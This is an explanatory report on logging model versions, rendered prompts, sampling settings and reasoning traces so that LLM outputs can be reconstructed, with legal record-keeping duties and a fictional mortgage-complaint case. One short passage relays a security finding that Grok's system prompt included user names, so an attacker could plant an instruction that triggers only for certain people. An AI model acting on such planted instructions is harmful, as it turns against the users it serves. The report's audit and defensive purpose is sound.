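# Recording Model Provenance and Reasoning Traces at Inference Time

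## What it takes to explain an AI output after the fact

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use large language models, which are programs that take in text and continue it, to answer customers, draft clinical notes, summarise job interviews and carry out tasks in other software. Weeks or months later, someone making a complaint or conducting an audit may ask what produced a particular answer. A reply has to start with the answer's provenance, meaning which model ran, what instructions it had, and which documents and data it was given. Most of this information comes together only at inference time, the few seconds when the model is running, and software discards much of it afterwards unless someone has set it up to keep a record.

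*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a retail bank deploys an assistant called BankGPT to answer mortgage questions, while human loan officers keep formal authority over lending. Months later, a loan officer escalates a complaint. A customer had followed BankGPT's guidance, and underwriters then told the customer that the product was unsuitable.

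The following fictional example adapts that case. On 3 March 2026, a customer asks her bank's mortgage assistant about a loan. The software retrieves the bank's affordability policy from a document store and calls a tool that looks up current interest rates, and the assistant then tells her that the loan suits her. On 1 December 2026, nearly nine months later, the bank receives her complaint that the loan did not suit her.

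### One model call

A model call is one request to a model and the response it returns. The bank's application assembles the request. It starts with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which might tell the model to follow the affordability policy and never to promise approval. It adds the customer's message and fills in a template with the date, her income and debts, and passages from the policy. The resulting text is the rendered prompt. The template is stored in a code repository, the policy in the document store, and her income in a customer database.

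OpenAI's developer guide to text generation compares the developer's instructions to a function in a programming language and the user's messages to its arguments. Someone who records only the instructions or only the messages cannot work out what the model received.

The request also names a model, using either a snapshot's name or an alias. A snapshot is a version that the provider does not change, and its name often includes a date. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a different snapshot over time. The two kinds of name can look alike. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has no date either, is itself a snapshot.

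On the provider's servers, software splits the rendered prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then computes a score, z, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

`p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)`

T is the temperature, one of the sampling parameters, which govern how the software chooses the next token. Suppose the reply so far reads "This loan is" and only three words can come next, each a single token for simplicity. At a temperature of 1, "suitable" has a probability of 0.6, "probably" 0.3 and "unsuitable" 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these probabilities to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Another sampling parameter, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold and drops the rest. With the temperature at 1 and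 top-p at 0.8, "suitable" and "probably" together reach 0.9, so the software can no longer choose "unsuitable".

The software draws one token from what remains, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next position. It stops when the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. Each token drawn becomes part of the input for later draws, which is one reason a second run can produce a different reply.

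Sometimes the model's output is a tool call, a request for outside software to run something such as a search or a database query. In the mortgage example, the model produces a structured request for the current rate on a given product. The bank's application runs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and makes another model call, which produces the text the customer reads. One reply can therefore depend on several model calls. Some of the work may also happen outside the bank. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation, which distinguishes tools that an Anthropic customer's own application executes from tools that Anthropic executes.

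Many current models also write intermediate text before the answer, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. It consists of sampled tokens, like the rest of the output. Providers differ in whether they return the raw trace, a shorter summary or neither. OpenAI warns developers that a response often contains more than one item, including tool calls and data about reasoning tokens. Its programming libraries have a shortcut that collects only the text of the answer. An application that saves only this text will not have the other items if someone asks for them later.

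### Reconstruction, replay and explanation

When the complaint reaches the bank, people will ask "what happened?" and mean different things. A compliance officer may want to know what went into the model and what came out. An engineer's instinct is to run the question again. The customer wants to know why the assistant told her what it did. Meeting one of these goals does not automatically meet the others.

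Reconstruction means establishing from records what went in, what ran and what came out. It requires the rendered prompt, the snapshot, the sampling parameters, the tool results and the output, all captured at the time and linked to one another, but it does not require running the model again. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) argues this for regulated software development, where a company has to show how each accepted change to its code came about. The company does not need exact repetition, the paper argues, provided it keeps the information that explains how the new state followed from the old one and why it was accepted. The paper's record of a run has four parts: the state before, the path the run took, the result of a check at the end, and the state after. For the bank, these would be the customer's question and data, the sequence of model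 calls and tool results, whatever check the reply had to pass, and the reply she saw.

Replay means running the same call again. It needs everything that reconstruction needs, and the provider must also still serve the snapshot. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page defines "shut down" as no longer accessible, and a bank that rents its model cannot restore one that has been shut down. The rate tool must return March's rate, but in December it will return December's by default. Even if these conditions are met, the output may differ, because numerical effects and the way servers batch requests can change results under settings meant to be deterministic.

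*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool that passes the provider a seed, a number meant to fix the random draws, but whose designers decline to promise identical output. They rely instead on a log with a hash of every prompt and response. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes, so the log can prove that a given text is the one the tool sent. The text can't be recovered from its hash, however, and by default the tool stores only the hashes. A bank that kept only this log could check a candidate prompt against it in December, but would have no saved prompts to check.

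Replay is still useful, mostly to developers. A team that changes a financial agent, a program in which a model plans steps and calls tools, can run the new version on saved cases and see which decisions change. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) uses replay to answer "what repeated?" and treats "what information supported this output?" as a further question, which requires keeping the evidence that was available during the run. The customer's complaint raises this further question. If a rerun in December also recommended the loan, the bank would learn something about the model's tendencies but very little about which policy text was in the prompt in March.

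Explaining an output means showing, with evidence, why the model produced it rather than another. This requires first reconstructing the inputs, but a complete list of inputs does not show which of them mattered. A model that recommended a loan may have relied on the customer's income, or it may have recommended the same loan to anyone. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of what would have changed the output. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the audit trails they propose provide traceability, "but not causal explanation". In their scenario, a bank still has to analyse logs and interview staff to find out why a customer received unsuitable advice.

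A reasoning trace may omit what determined the answer, even though it reads like an explanation, and often the record does not contain the trace at all. Solozobov took one worked example from each of six vendors' tracing systems and classified which properties of an agent's decision an investigator could recover. Completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, and the reasoning trace was the only gap that did not depend on the vendor. This was a pilot with a single annotator, using demonstration traces from a software repository, so the percentages describe those examples and are weak evidence about systems in real use.

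Some explanations lie outside the model. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that problems often come from the purposes a system serves, its designers' assumptions and the organisation around it. If the bank's document store had held an out-of-date affordability policy in March, a perfect account of the model's internal workings would have missed the fault. Records are most often missing because the people who build and run a system don't think to keep them, which Cobbe, Lee and Singh call "unwitting opacity".

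People who complain usually want a justification as well as an explanation. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) adopts a distinction from earlier work on contestable decisions, in which an explanation describes how a decision came about and a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. The bank might explain the reply completely and still have to concede that the advice was bad. Brandes asks that a reader of a decision record be able to re-derive the decision or see exactly why that is impossible. This standard suits model calls well, because an honest note that a call cannot be repeated is more useful than a rerun presented as proof. Brandes also gives the best reason for making the record on the day, which is that a reader cannot tell a later record from a rationalisation, even if it is accurate.

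### What an ordinary log leaves out

Nearly every web application keeps a log. For the customer's question in March it might contain this line:

`2026-03-03T14:12:08Z user=48213 POST /assistant/message status=200 1840ms`

A customer sent a message at 14:12, and the server replied in just under two seconds. The status code 200 means that the request succeeded, regardless of whether the advice was good. Because this log line omits the prompt, the model and the reply, it can't be used to reconstruct the exchange, replay it or explain the output.

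Keeping more log entries of the same kind does not help much. TechTarget, a publisher of technology journalism, distinguishes records of what happened, when, who did it and whether it was completed from a "decision trail", which records the evidence available, what the AI summarised or recommended, what the human reviewer saw, and who owned the final decision. In its main example, hiring, a recruiter may make the final decision on a candidate after reading only a software-written summary of an interview. A log of the recruiter's click preserves neither the summary nor the interview.

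Saving both the question and the answer is better, and many teams stop there. *The AI Audit Trail From AI Policy to AI Proof*, an article from ISACA, the professional association of IT auditors, describes the result as only a transcript. It gives the hypothetical example of an internal assistant that correctly answers a question about executive pay using data the requester had no right to see. The transcript shows the answer but not what the system retrieved, whether the requester had permission, or whether any policy check ran.

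*Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested how much evidence an auditor, itself a language model, could recover from 44 run records of a system in which language-model agents develop trading strategies. With only the final files, the auditor recovered 27.6% of the requested evidence. Adding the intermediate files in no particular order raised this to 43.2%. When the same files were sorted by stage of work and linked to each other, it recovered all of the evidence, and all 44 decisions could be replayed, compared with none in the other two conditions. The auditor had a limited number of lookups, so the 43.2% partly reflects the difficulty of searching unsorted files. The replays reran only the validation and the backtesting (trying a strategy on past market data). They took the model's own proposal from the saved record, so they depended on that output having been kept.

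In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) reviewed the documentation of 47 commercial platforms that companies use to release software or run models. He found none whose default record contains a content-based fingerprint of the model version, instructions, tool definitions, and retrieval and runtime settings together. The survey covers only what vendors document, and a bank can add to the default record.

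Ojewale and colleagues define an "audit trail" as a chronological, tamper-evident record of lifecycle events and governance decisions. It links models, data versions, configurations and evaluations to the people responsible and to their approvals, waivers and limits on use. It includes both kinds of record that *Accountability Capture* (2025) distinguishes: records from a system, which describe how it actually functioned, and records about it. The approval that a risk committee signed is a record about the mortgage assistant, while the prompt of 3 March is a record from it, which only the assistant's own software can supply, while it runs.

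### The questions the bank must answer

Ojewale and colleagues observe that in many organisations the facts needed to explain an output are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files, deployment logs and email threads. They describe the same difficulty at a health system whose assistant, NoteAssist, drafts visit notes for clinicians. The safety office notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups after abnormal test results. To find out whether NoteAssist contributed, reviewers need to know which version and which templates were active at each visit, and how often clinicians accepted its drafts with few changes.

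On 1 December the bank has a name, a date and a complaint, and possibly a regulator who will want to see its answers. It has to establish:

- Which snapshot produced the reply on 3 March, and did the application ask for it by a fixed name or through an alias?
- What exact text did the model receive, including the system prompt and the figures for her income and debts?
- Which version of the affordability policy did the search return, and which passages of it reached the prompt?
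- What did the application send to the rate-lookup tool, and what came back?
- Which sampling parameters applied?
- Did the model produce a reasoning trace, and did the bank receive and keep any of it?
- Did any safeguard check the reply or alter it, and what words did the customer finally see?
- Who had approved this configuration, for which customers, and had anyone changed it since the approval?
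- Why did the reply call the loan suitable?
- Was that advice acceptable under the policy in force on the day?

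## What regulators, courts and affected people can ask for

A law may oblige the bank to answer some of the ten questions it faces on 1 December, while answering the others is only good practice. To sort them, the bank can take each legal text that might apply and establish who may ask, about which event, from what date, and for how long afterwards. It can then work out what records it would need to answer truthfully. For example, if the bank has a duty to notice changes in a system, it may be asked which version was running on 3 March, and it can answer only if the version was recorded.

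Working out what regulators, courts and affected people can ask for takes judgment, because few of the legal texts mention prompts, snapshots or anything else specific to language models. Draft standards, regulators' reports and research papers also give companies plenty of advice that reads like law but is not binding.

### What the EU AI Act requires a system to log

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its main record-keeping duties to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are part of products, such as medical devices, that are regulated by the laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Others serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or assessing a person's creditworthiness. An assistant that only describes mortgage products probably falls outside Annex III. The fictional bank's assistant is harder to classify, because it takes a customer's income and debts and tells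 her that a loan suits her. If underwriters use that assessment, the case for calling it high-risk is much stronger.

The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds an assistant on a model rented from another company and runs it under the bank's own brand can be both, so the provider is not always the company that supplies the model.

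According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", to the provider's monitoring of the system after its release, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in use. Only systems for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, have a minimum list of what the logs must contain. They must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

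For every other system, Article 12 does not list the fields a log must contain. It does not mention the model version, prompt, sampling parameters, output or reasoning trace. It also does not specify a format, a level of detail or a method of protecting the log from alteration. Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to state the system's version, but this does not establish which snapshot handled a particular customer's question.

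A bank would still be unwise to leave the model version out of its logs. A substantial modification is, roughly, a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. An investigator can hardly identify such a change without knowing which version was running before and after it. The purpose of the log therefore implies recording the version, though the article never states this. The same argument is much weaker for reasoning traces, because a trace might help someone investigate a risk, but a company can detect modifications and monitor performance without one.

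### The logging standards are still drafts

Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail. They are voluntary, but once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Two logging standards are in preparation.

The international logging standard is ISO/IEC 24970. Voting on its draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), closed on 10 February 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final-draft stage by 5 June and that neither logging standard was final. DIN, the German standards body, already uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 in its project entry for *Artificial intelligence* but lists the European text as a final draft. A company designing its logs now can treat the standard as close to settled, but not yet as a basis for claiming compliance.

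The 2025 draft groups the events that should trigger a log entry into ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. These events include users' requests and their outcomes, software errors, model drift (a gradual change in how well a model performs) and suspected attacks. The draft also separates required information from recommended information. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, which is a good reason to review a log's design after launch.

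CEN's draft European standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), entered public enquiry on 28 May 2026 and refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for some of its requirements. It is more demanding on traceability than Article 12. Logs should allow an authority or the provider to reconstruct how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. If that wording survives, a log with no version information will be difficult to defend. Where a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider would also have to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

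Researchers and engineers recommend more specific records. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide matches each purpose in Article 12 with an engineering practice. An inference log can reveal which inputs caused unwanted behaviour and whether performance is drifting, while versioned data lets a team find the dataset behind a model. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that high-risk work shared by people and AI needs records beyond inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. This is a persuasive account of how things go wrong, since a model's inputs and outputs would not show that a loan officer approved every recommendation without reading it. It is less secure as a reading of the law, because Article 12 leaves the choice of events to be worked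 out from broad purposes.

### When the duties start and how long logs must last

None of the logging duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. Articles 12, 19 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. The legislators said they postponed the duties because standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

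Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that relies on this exemption needs evidence that the design has stayed the same. It is unclear from the text whether a design changes significantly when a model supplier points an alias at a new snapshot, but a dated record of snapshots would at least show when the switch happened.

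Once the duties apply, providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19 covers providers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 19*), and Article 26(6) covers deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Companies must keep only the logs under their control, so a bank does not have to keep logs that its model supplier records and never shares. Other laws, especially on personal data, can change the period, and a later section covers erasure. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

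A bank that deleted its logs at the legal minimum of six months would have had nothing to show the customer. It would have deleted the 3 March logs on 3 September, and she complained on 1 December. The bank could hardly argue, though, that six months is an appropriate period for a product that people repay over decades.

Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also request documentation. They do so through the authority that supervises the AI market, which can in turn request it from the provider or deployer. These bodies are entitled to receive the documentation in accessible language and a machine-readable format, so screenshots would serve them poorly.

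### What an affected person can ask

Article 86, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* page, gives people affected by certain decisions the right to an explanation. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly and meaningfully explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The law firm Steptoe lists the exceptions, including safety components of critical infrastructure and cases where other EU law already provides this right.

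The start date is unclear. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX of the Act, and the Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III. On a plain reading, Article 86 has applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are among the postponed provisions, and the exemption for older systems refers to the whole Act. A deployer could therefore argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027, though a cautious deployer would prepare now to answer requests.

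Article 86 may not help the mortgage customer even then, because it concerns decisions and she is complaining about advice. If an underwriter relied on the assistant's assessment when approving the loan, the customer can ask what part it played. To answer, the bank would need a record of the assistant's output, the underwriter's action and how the two were linked. If only the customer saw the assistant's reply, it is hard to identify a decision for the bank to explain.

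Article 86 does not define a meaningful explanation. BEUC (2026), a European consumer advocacy organisation, argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. The EU's highest court has taken a similar view of an older right that already applies under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

An Austrian operator refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. She asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" to which Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on her case, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22), on 27 February 2025.

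The CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. According to the court's press release, the person must be able to understand and challenge the decision. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

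A company may object that its method is a trade secret. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court requires the company to explain the procedure and principles but not to disclose the algorithm itself. If secrecy is disputed, the company must show the material to the authority or court in closed proceedings, where the authority or court weighs the competing interests. A company can therefore cite secrecy to limit who sees a record, but this is a poor reason for not keeping one.

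For a language model, the words "actually applied" matter most. A general description of how the assistant works would not identify the data it received about this customer, so the bank needs the rendered prompt. A record alone is not enough to compare results under different data. Someone has to change her income or debts and test how the answer changes. A reasoning trace cannot replace the prompt or the test, because it may omit what determined the answer. A customer given ten pages of it could also fairly say that it was neither concise nor intelligible.

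This GDPR right also applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read this broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox explains that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, if a bank's underwriters nearly always follow the assistant, the rule could still apply even though a human signs the decision. The mortgage customer also has a simpler right, under Article 15, to request a copy of the personal data the bank holds about her. This would include her side of the conversation and the figures in the prompt, if the bank kept them.

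### American rules in finance, health care and hiring

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 12. Older sector-specific record-keeping rules apply instead, and they often cover AI records without mentioning AI.

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, included a section on generative AI in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. FINRA suggests that firms store logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. It also warns that the multi-step reasoning of AI agents can make outcomes difficult to trace. The section comes closer to describing an inference record than any of the binding texts, but the report creates no new legal requirements. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, which is binding, requires brokers to keep the communications they send and receive relating to their business for at least three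 years, the first two in an easily accessible place. The rule would normally cover a chatbot's reply to a client about an investment. It is less clear whether it covers a rendered prompt, which the firm's own software writes and no client reads.

Banks have had separate guidance on model risk since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7. The agencies asked banks to document a model well enough for people unfamiliar with it to understand how it works and what its limits are. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. Such guidance sets no retention period for a single model call. However, Regulation B, the binding rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications, and the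 recorded information used to evaluate them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. If an American underwriter had used the assistant's assessment, the bank would have had to keep it. A chat before any application might fall outside the rule.

In health care, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to providers, insurers and the contractors that handle electronic patient data for them. Its audit-controls standard requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing that data. For NoteAssist, the note-drafting assistant described earlier, a log of which clinician opened which draft and when would meet much of this standard, but it would not identify the model or template behind the draft, which the safety office needs. The rule also requires organisations to keep their security policies, and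 written records of the actions it requires them to document, for six years. It does not state that these records include raw audit logs. Many advisers recommend keeping logs for six years anyway, and state law usually determines how long the finished medical record must be kept.

California's hiring rule is the broadest of these. Since 1 October 2025, regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council have required employers to keep automated-decision system data for at least four years after the record is made or the employment decision it concerns, whichever is later. The rule applies even if the system only helps a person decide. The data includes anything used in applying the system or resulting from it, as well as data used to customise it for the employer. An interview summary written by software would qualify if the software helps decide whom to hire. The words "resulting from" could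 also cover a reasoning trace that the employer received, though the regulations do not mention reasoning traces.

### Matching questions to evidence

The table restates these duties as questions about the record. The third column lists only binding rules, each subject to the conditions and dates above. The last column lists recommendations and drafts.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What the law requires | What advisers and drafts add |
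|---|---|---|---|
| Which version ran? | The snapshot, with the versions of the system prompt and templates | Article 12 implies a version but does not name one | FINRA suggests tracking versions; the CEN draft expects proof that the system matched the marketed version |
| What did the model receive about this person? | The rendered prompt | GDPR: access to personal data the company holds. California: four years for hiring data | FINRA suggests storing prompts |
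| What did the person receive? | The final text, as displayed, with its time | Rule 17a-4: three years for brokers' communications. California: four years for hiring data | FINRA suggests storing outputs |
| What other information shaped a credit decision? | Retrieved passages, tool results and the assistant's assessment | Regulation B: 25 months if the lender used them to evaluate an application | The *Interaction-Trace Gap* paper asks for records of how people used the output |
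| Who used the system, and who checked the result? | User identities, access times, reviews and edits | HIPAA: a record of activity in systems with patient data. Article 12: the people who verified a biometric match | The same paper asks for evidence that oversight took place |
| What part did the AI play in the decision? | The output, linked to the human action and the final decision | Article 86: a clear and meaningful explanation | BEUC wants enough detail for an effective challenge |
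| Would different data have changed the result? | The rendered prompt, plus tests with altered values | GDPR: an intelligible account of how the company used the data; such a comparison may suffice | |
| What reasoning text did the model write? | The reasoning trace or summary, labelled as one or the other | No rule here names it; California's wording may cover it | FINRA warns that agents' reasoning is hard to trace |
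| Is the system becoming less reliable or causing harm? | Logs from many calls, with errors and incidents | Article 12: events relevant to risk and monitoring, kept for at least six months | appliedAI Institute recommends using inference logs to detect drift |

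## Why configuration files do not show what ran

If someone asks which version answered the customer on 3 March, the bank's engineers will probably start by opening a configuration file, a short text stored with the application's code that lists the settings the application should use. The bank's file might look like this, and nobody has edited it since 14 January 2026:

```
model: lender-chat-latest
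fallback_model: lender-chat-small
temperature: 0.2
system_prompt: prompts/mortgage_v12.txt
new_affordability_wording: 10%
```

A configuration file records what the engineers intended. Even if every line is accurate, the file can be wrong about a particular model call, because software sets many of the details after the engineers save the file. Some of that software runs on computers the bank doesn't own.

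### How a model call departs from the file

The first line contains an alias, "lender-chat-latest". If the provider pointed it at a new snapshot on 20 February, the file would look the same before and after that date, and an engineer who looked up the alias in December would find the snapshot it pointed to then. Writing the snapshot's own name in the file solves this problem, though not the others.

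The second line names a fallback, a model that the application calls if the main one doesn't reply in time. The file doesn't show which of the two answered at 14:12. Providers sometimes switch models too. In February 2026, OpenAI rerouted some users of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, when its automated checks flagged possible misuse for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page, on-screen notices of rerouting at first existed only in a test version of one tool. In *Ask HN* (2026), an unverified forum post, a user who expected GPT-5.3-Codex reports finding the name "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the logged response. Companies that called the model from their own software were to get an error instead of an answer from another model, according to OpenAI's terms as a user quotes them in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*.

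The last line is a feature flag, a switch that changes the software's behaviour for some users without a new release. Here, one customer in ten gets a prompt with new wording about affordability, and the file doesn't show whether the complainant was one of them. Staged rollouts, in which a company tries a change on a few servers before the rest, create the same uncertainty while both versions are running. Flags can also sit inside a prompt template. In May 2025 xAI published the template for its Grok 3 chatbot, which a Chinese developer site reposted as Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025). One switch adds a line about searching the web and another adds a passage about remembering earlier conversations, so these two switches alone produce four system prompts from one file.

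Even if every flag is known, someone who reads the bank's `mortgage_v12.txt` in December will find a blank for the customer's income but not the figure. The values that fill the blanks can also change how the model behaves. In December 2024, Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, relayed on his weblog a security finding that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. An attacker could therefore plant an instruction that took effect only for people with a particular name, and nobody could have predicted this from the template alone.

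The bank's file sets the temperature but not top-p, and it has no setting for whether the model should reason before answering. The provider fills such gaps with its own defaults. In September 2025 Willison tried to use OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, to compare xAI's Grok 4 Fast with and without reasoning. He left the reasoning setting out of the run that was meant to have no reasoning. He then discovered that OpenRouter turned reasoning on by default, so he had to discard the result.

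Defaults can also change. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding tool, from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze during long periods of thinking, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). A developer who had never set the effort would have seen different behaviour on 3 and 5 March with identical settings. This was one of three changes that reached different groups of users at different times. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not at first reproduce the problems users reported, either in its staff's own use of the tool or in its tests.

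A setting in the file may have no effect. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve a model, by sending each one 20 prompts at temperatures of 0 and 1 and comparing the openings of the replies. Six of the 36 endpoints classified this way showed no significant difference between the two temperatures. If the bank's provider ran such an endpoint, it would ignore the line `temperature: 0.2`.

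Finally, a provider can change what it runs under the same model name. It might install new serving software, adjust the model to resist a new kind of attack, or save money with a quantised copy, which stores the model's weights (its learned numbers) less precisely. The bank's file could name the exact snapshot throughout, and its engineers would have no reason to suspect a change.

### Anthropic's misrouted requests

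Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded some of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025, while customers kept using the same model names.

On 5 August, 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers set up for a forthcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

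About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message misrouted. Because the routing was "sticky", later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. The misrouting rate peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The other two faults affected how the servers chose tokens. From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer. Code deployed at about the same time exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip, and the servers sometimes failed to consider the most probable token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault in Claude Haiku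 3.5. It also suspected the fault in Sonnet 4 and undid the change, although it could not reproduce the fault there.

A company using Sonnet 4 in those weeks could have had an accurate configuration file that showed no sign of the misrouting. Nor could it have settled a complaint about a single answer using the published percentages. If it knew only that the answer came from the worst hour, it could estimate the chance that the request had been misrouted at roughly one in six.

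Anthropic did not open its investigation until late August, more than two weeks after the first fault began. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand, and its account describes the faults as accidents. The configuration file looks the same whether a change was accidental or deliberate, so the distinction makes little difference to someone reconstructing an answer.

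### Measuring silent changes from outside

Few providers publish accounts like this, so outsiders have tried to detect changes themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test cheap enough to run every hour. The test sends an endpoint the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token. Log probabilities are much more informative than the token alone, because a small change to a model may shift all of them slightly without changing which token it returns.

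Identical requests don't return identical log probabilities, for numerical reasons that the next section covers. The researchers therefore collect several responses from each of two periods, average the log probability of each token within each period, and measure how far apart the averages are:

`S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i(before) − a_i(after)|`

Here n is the number of different tokens that appear in the responses, and a_i is the average log probability of token i. A token missing from a response gets the lowest value in that response. In the earlier example, the three words had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If these changed to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, the log probabilities would change by 0.18, 0.15 and 0.41, and S would be about 0.25.

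To judge whether a value of S could be due to chance, the test pools the responses from both periods, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S. If hardly any random split gives an S as large as the original, the two periods probably differ.

Chauvin and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves. They took five small open-weight models and made 58 altered versions of each by training them a little more, deleting some weights or adding noise. Using ten responses from each side of a comparison, the test scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time on average. A rival test that used 100 algebra questions did so 87.8% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the one-token test may not be more accurate, but it is much cheaper. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the one-token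 test and $332 with the algebra questions.

They then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. Because they could not know when a real change had occurred, they used a stricter rule than in the laboratory. They compared each run of 24 responses with the next and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the shift in the three-word example would have been too small to report.

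There were 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven of the ten providers. That is 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year of monitoring.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
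| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

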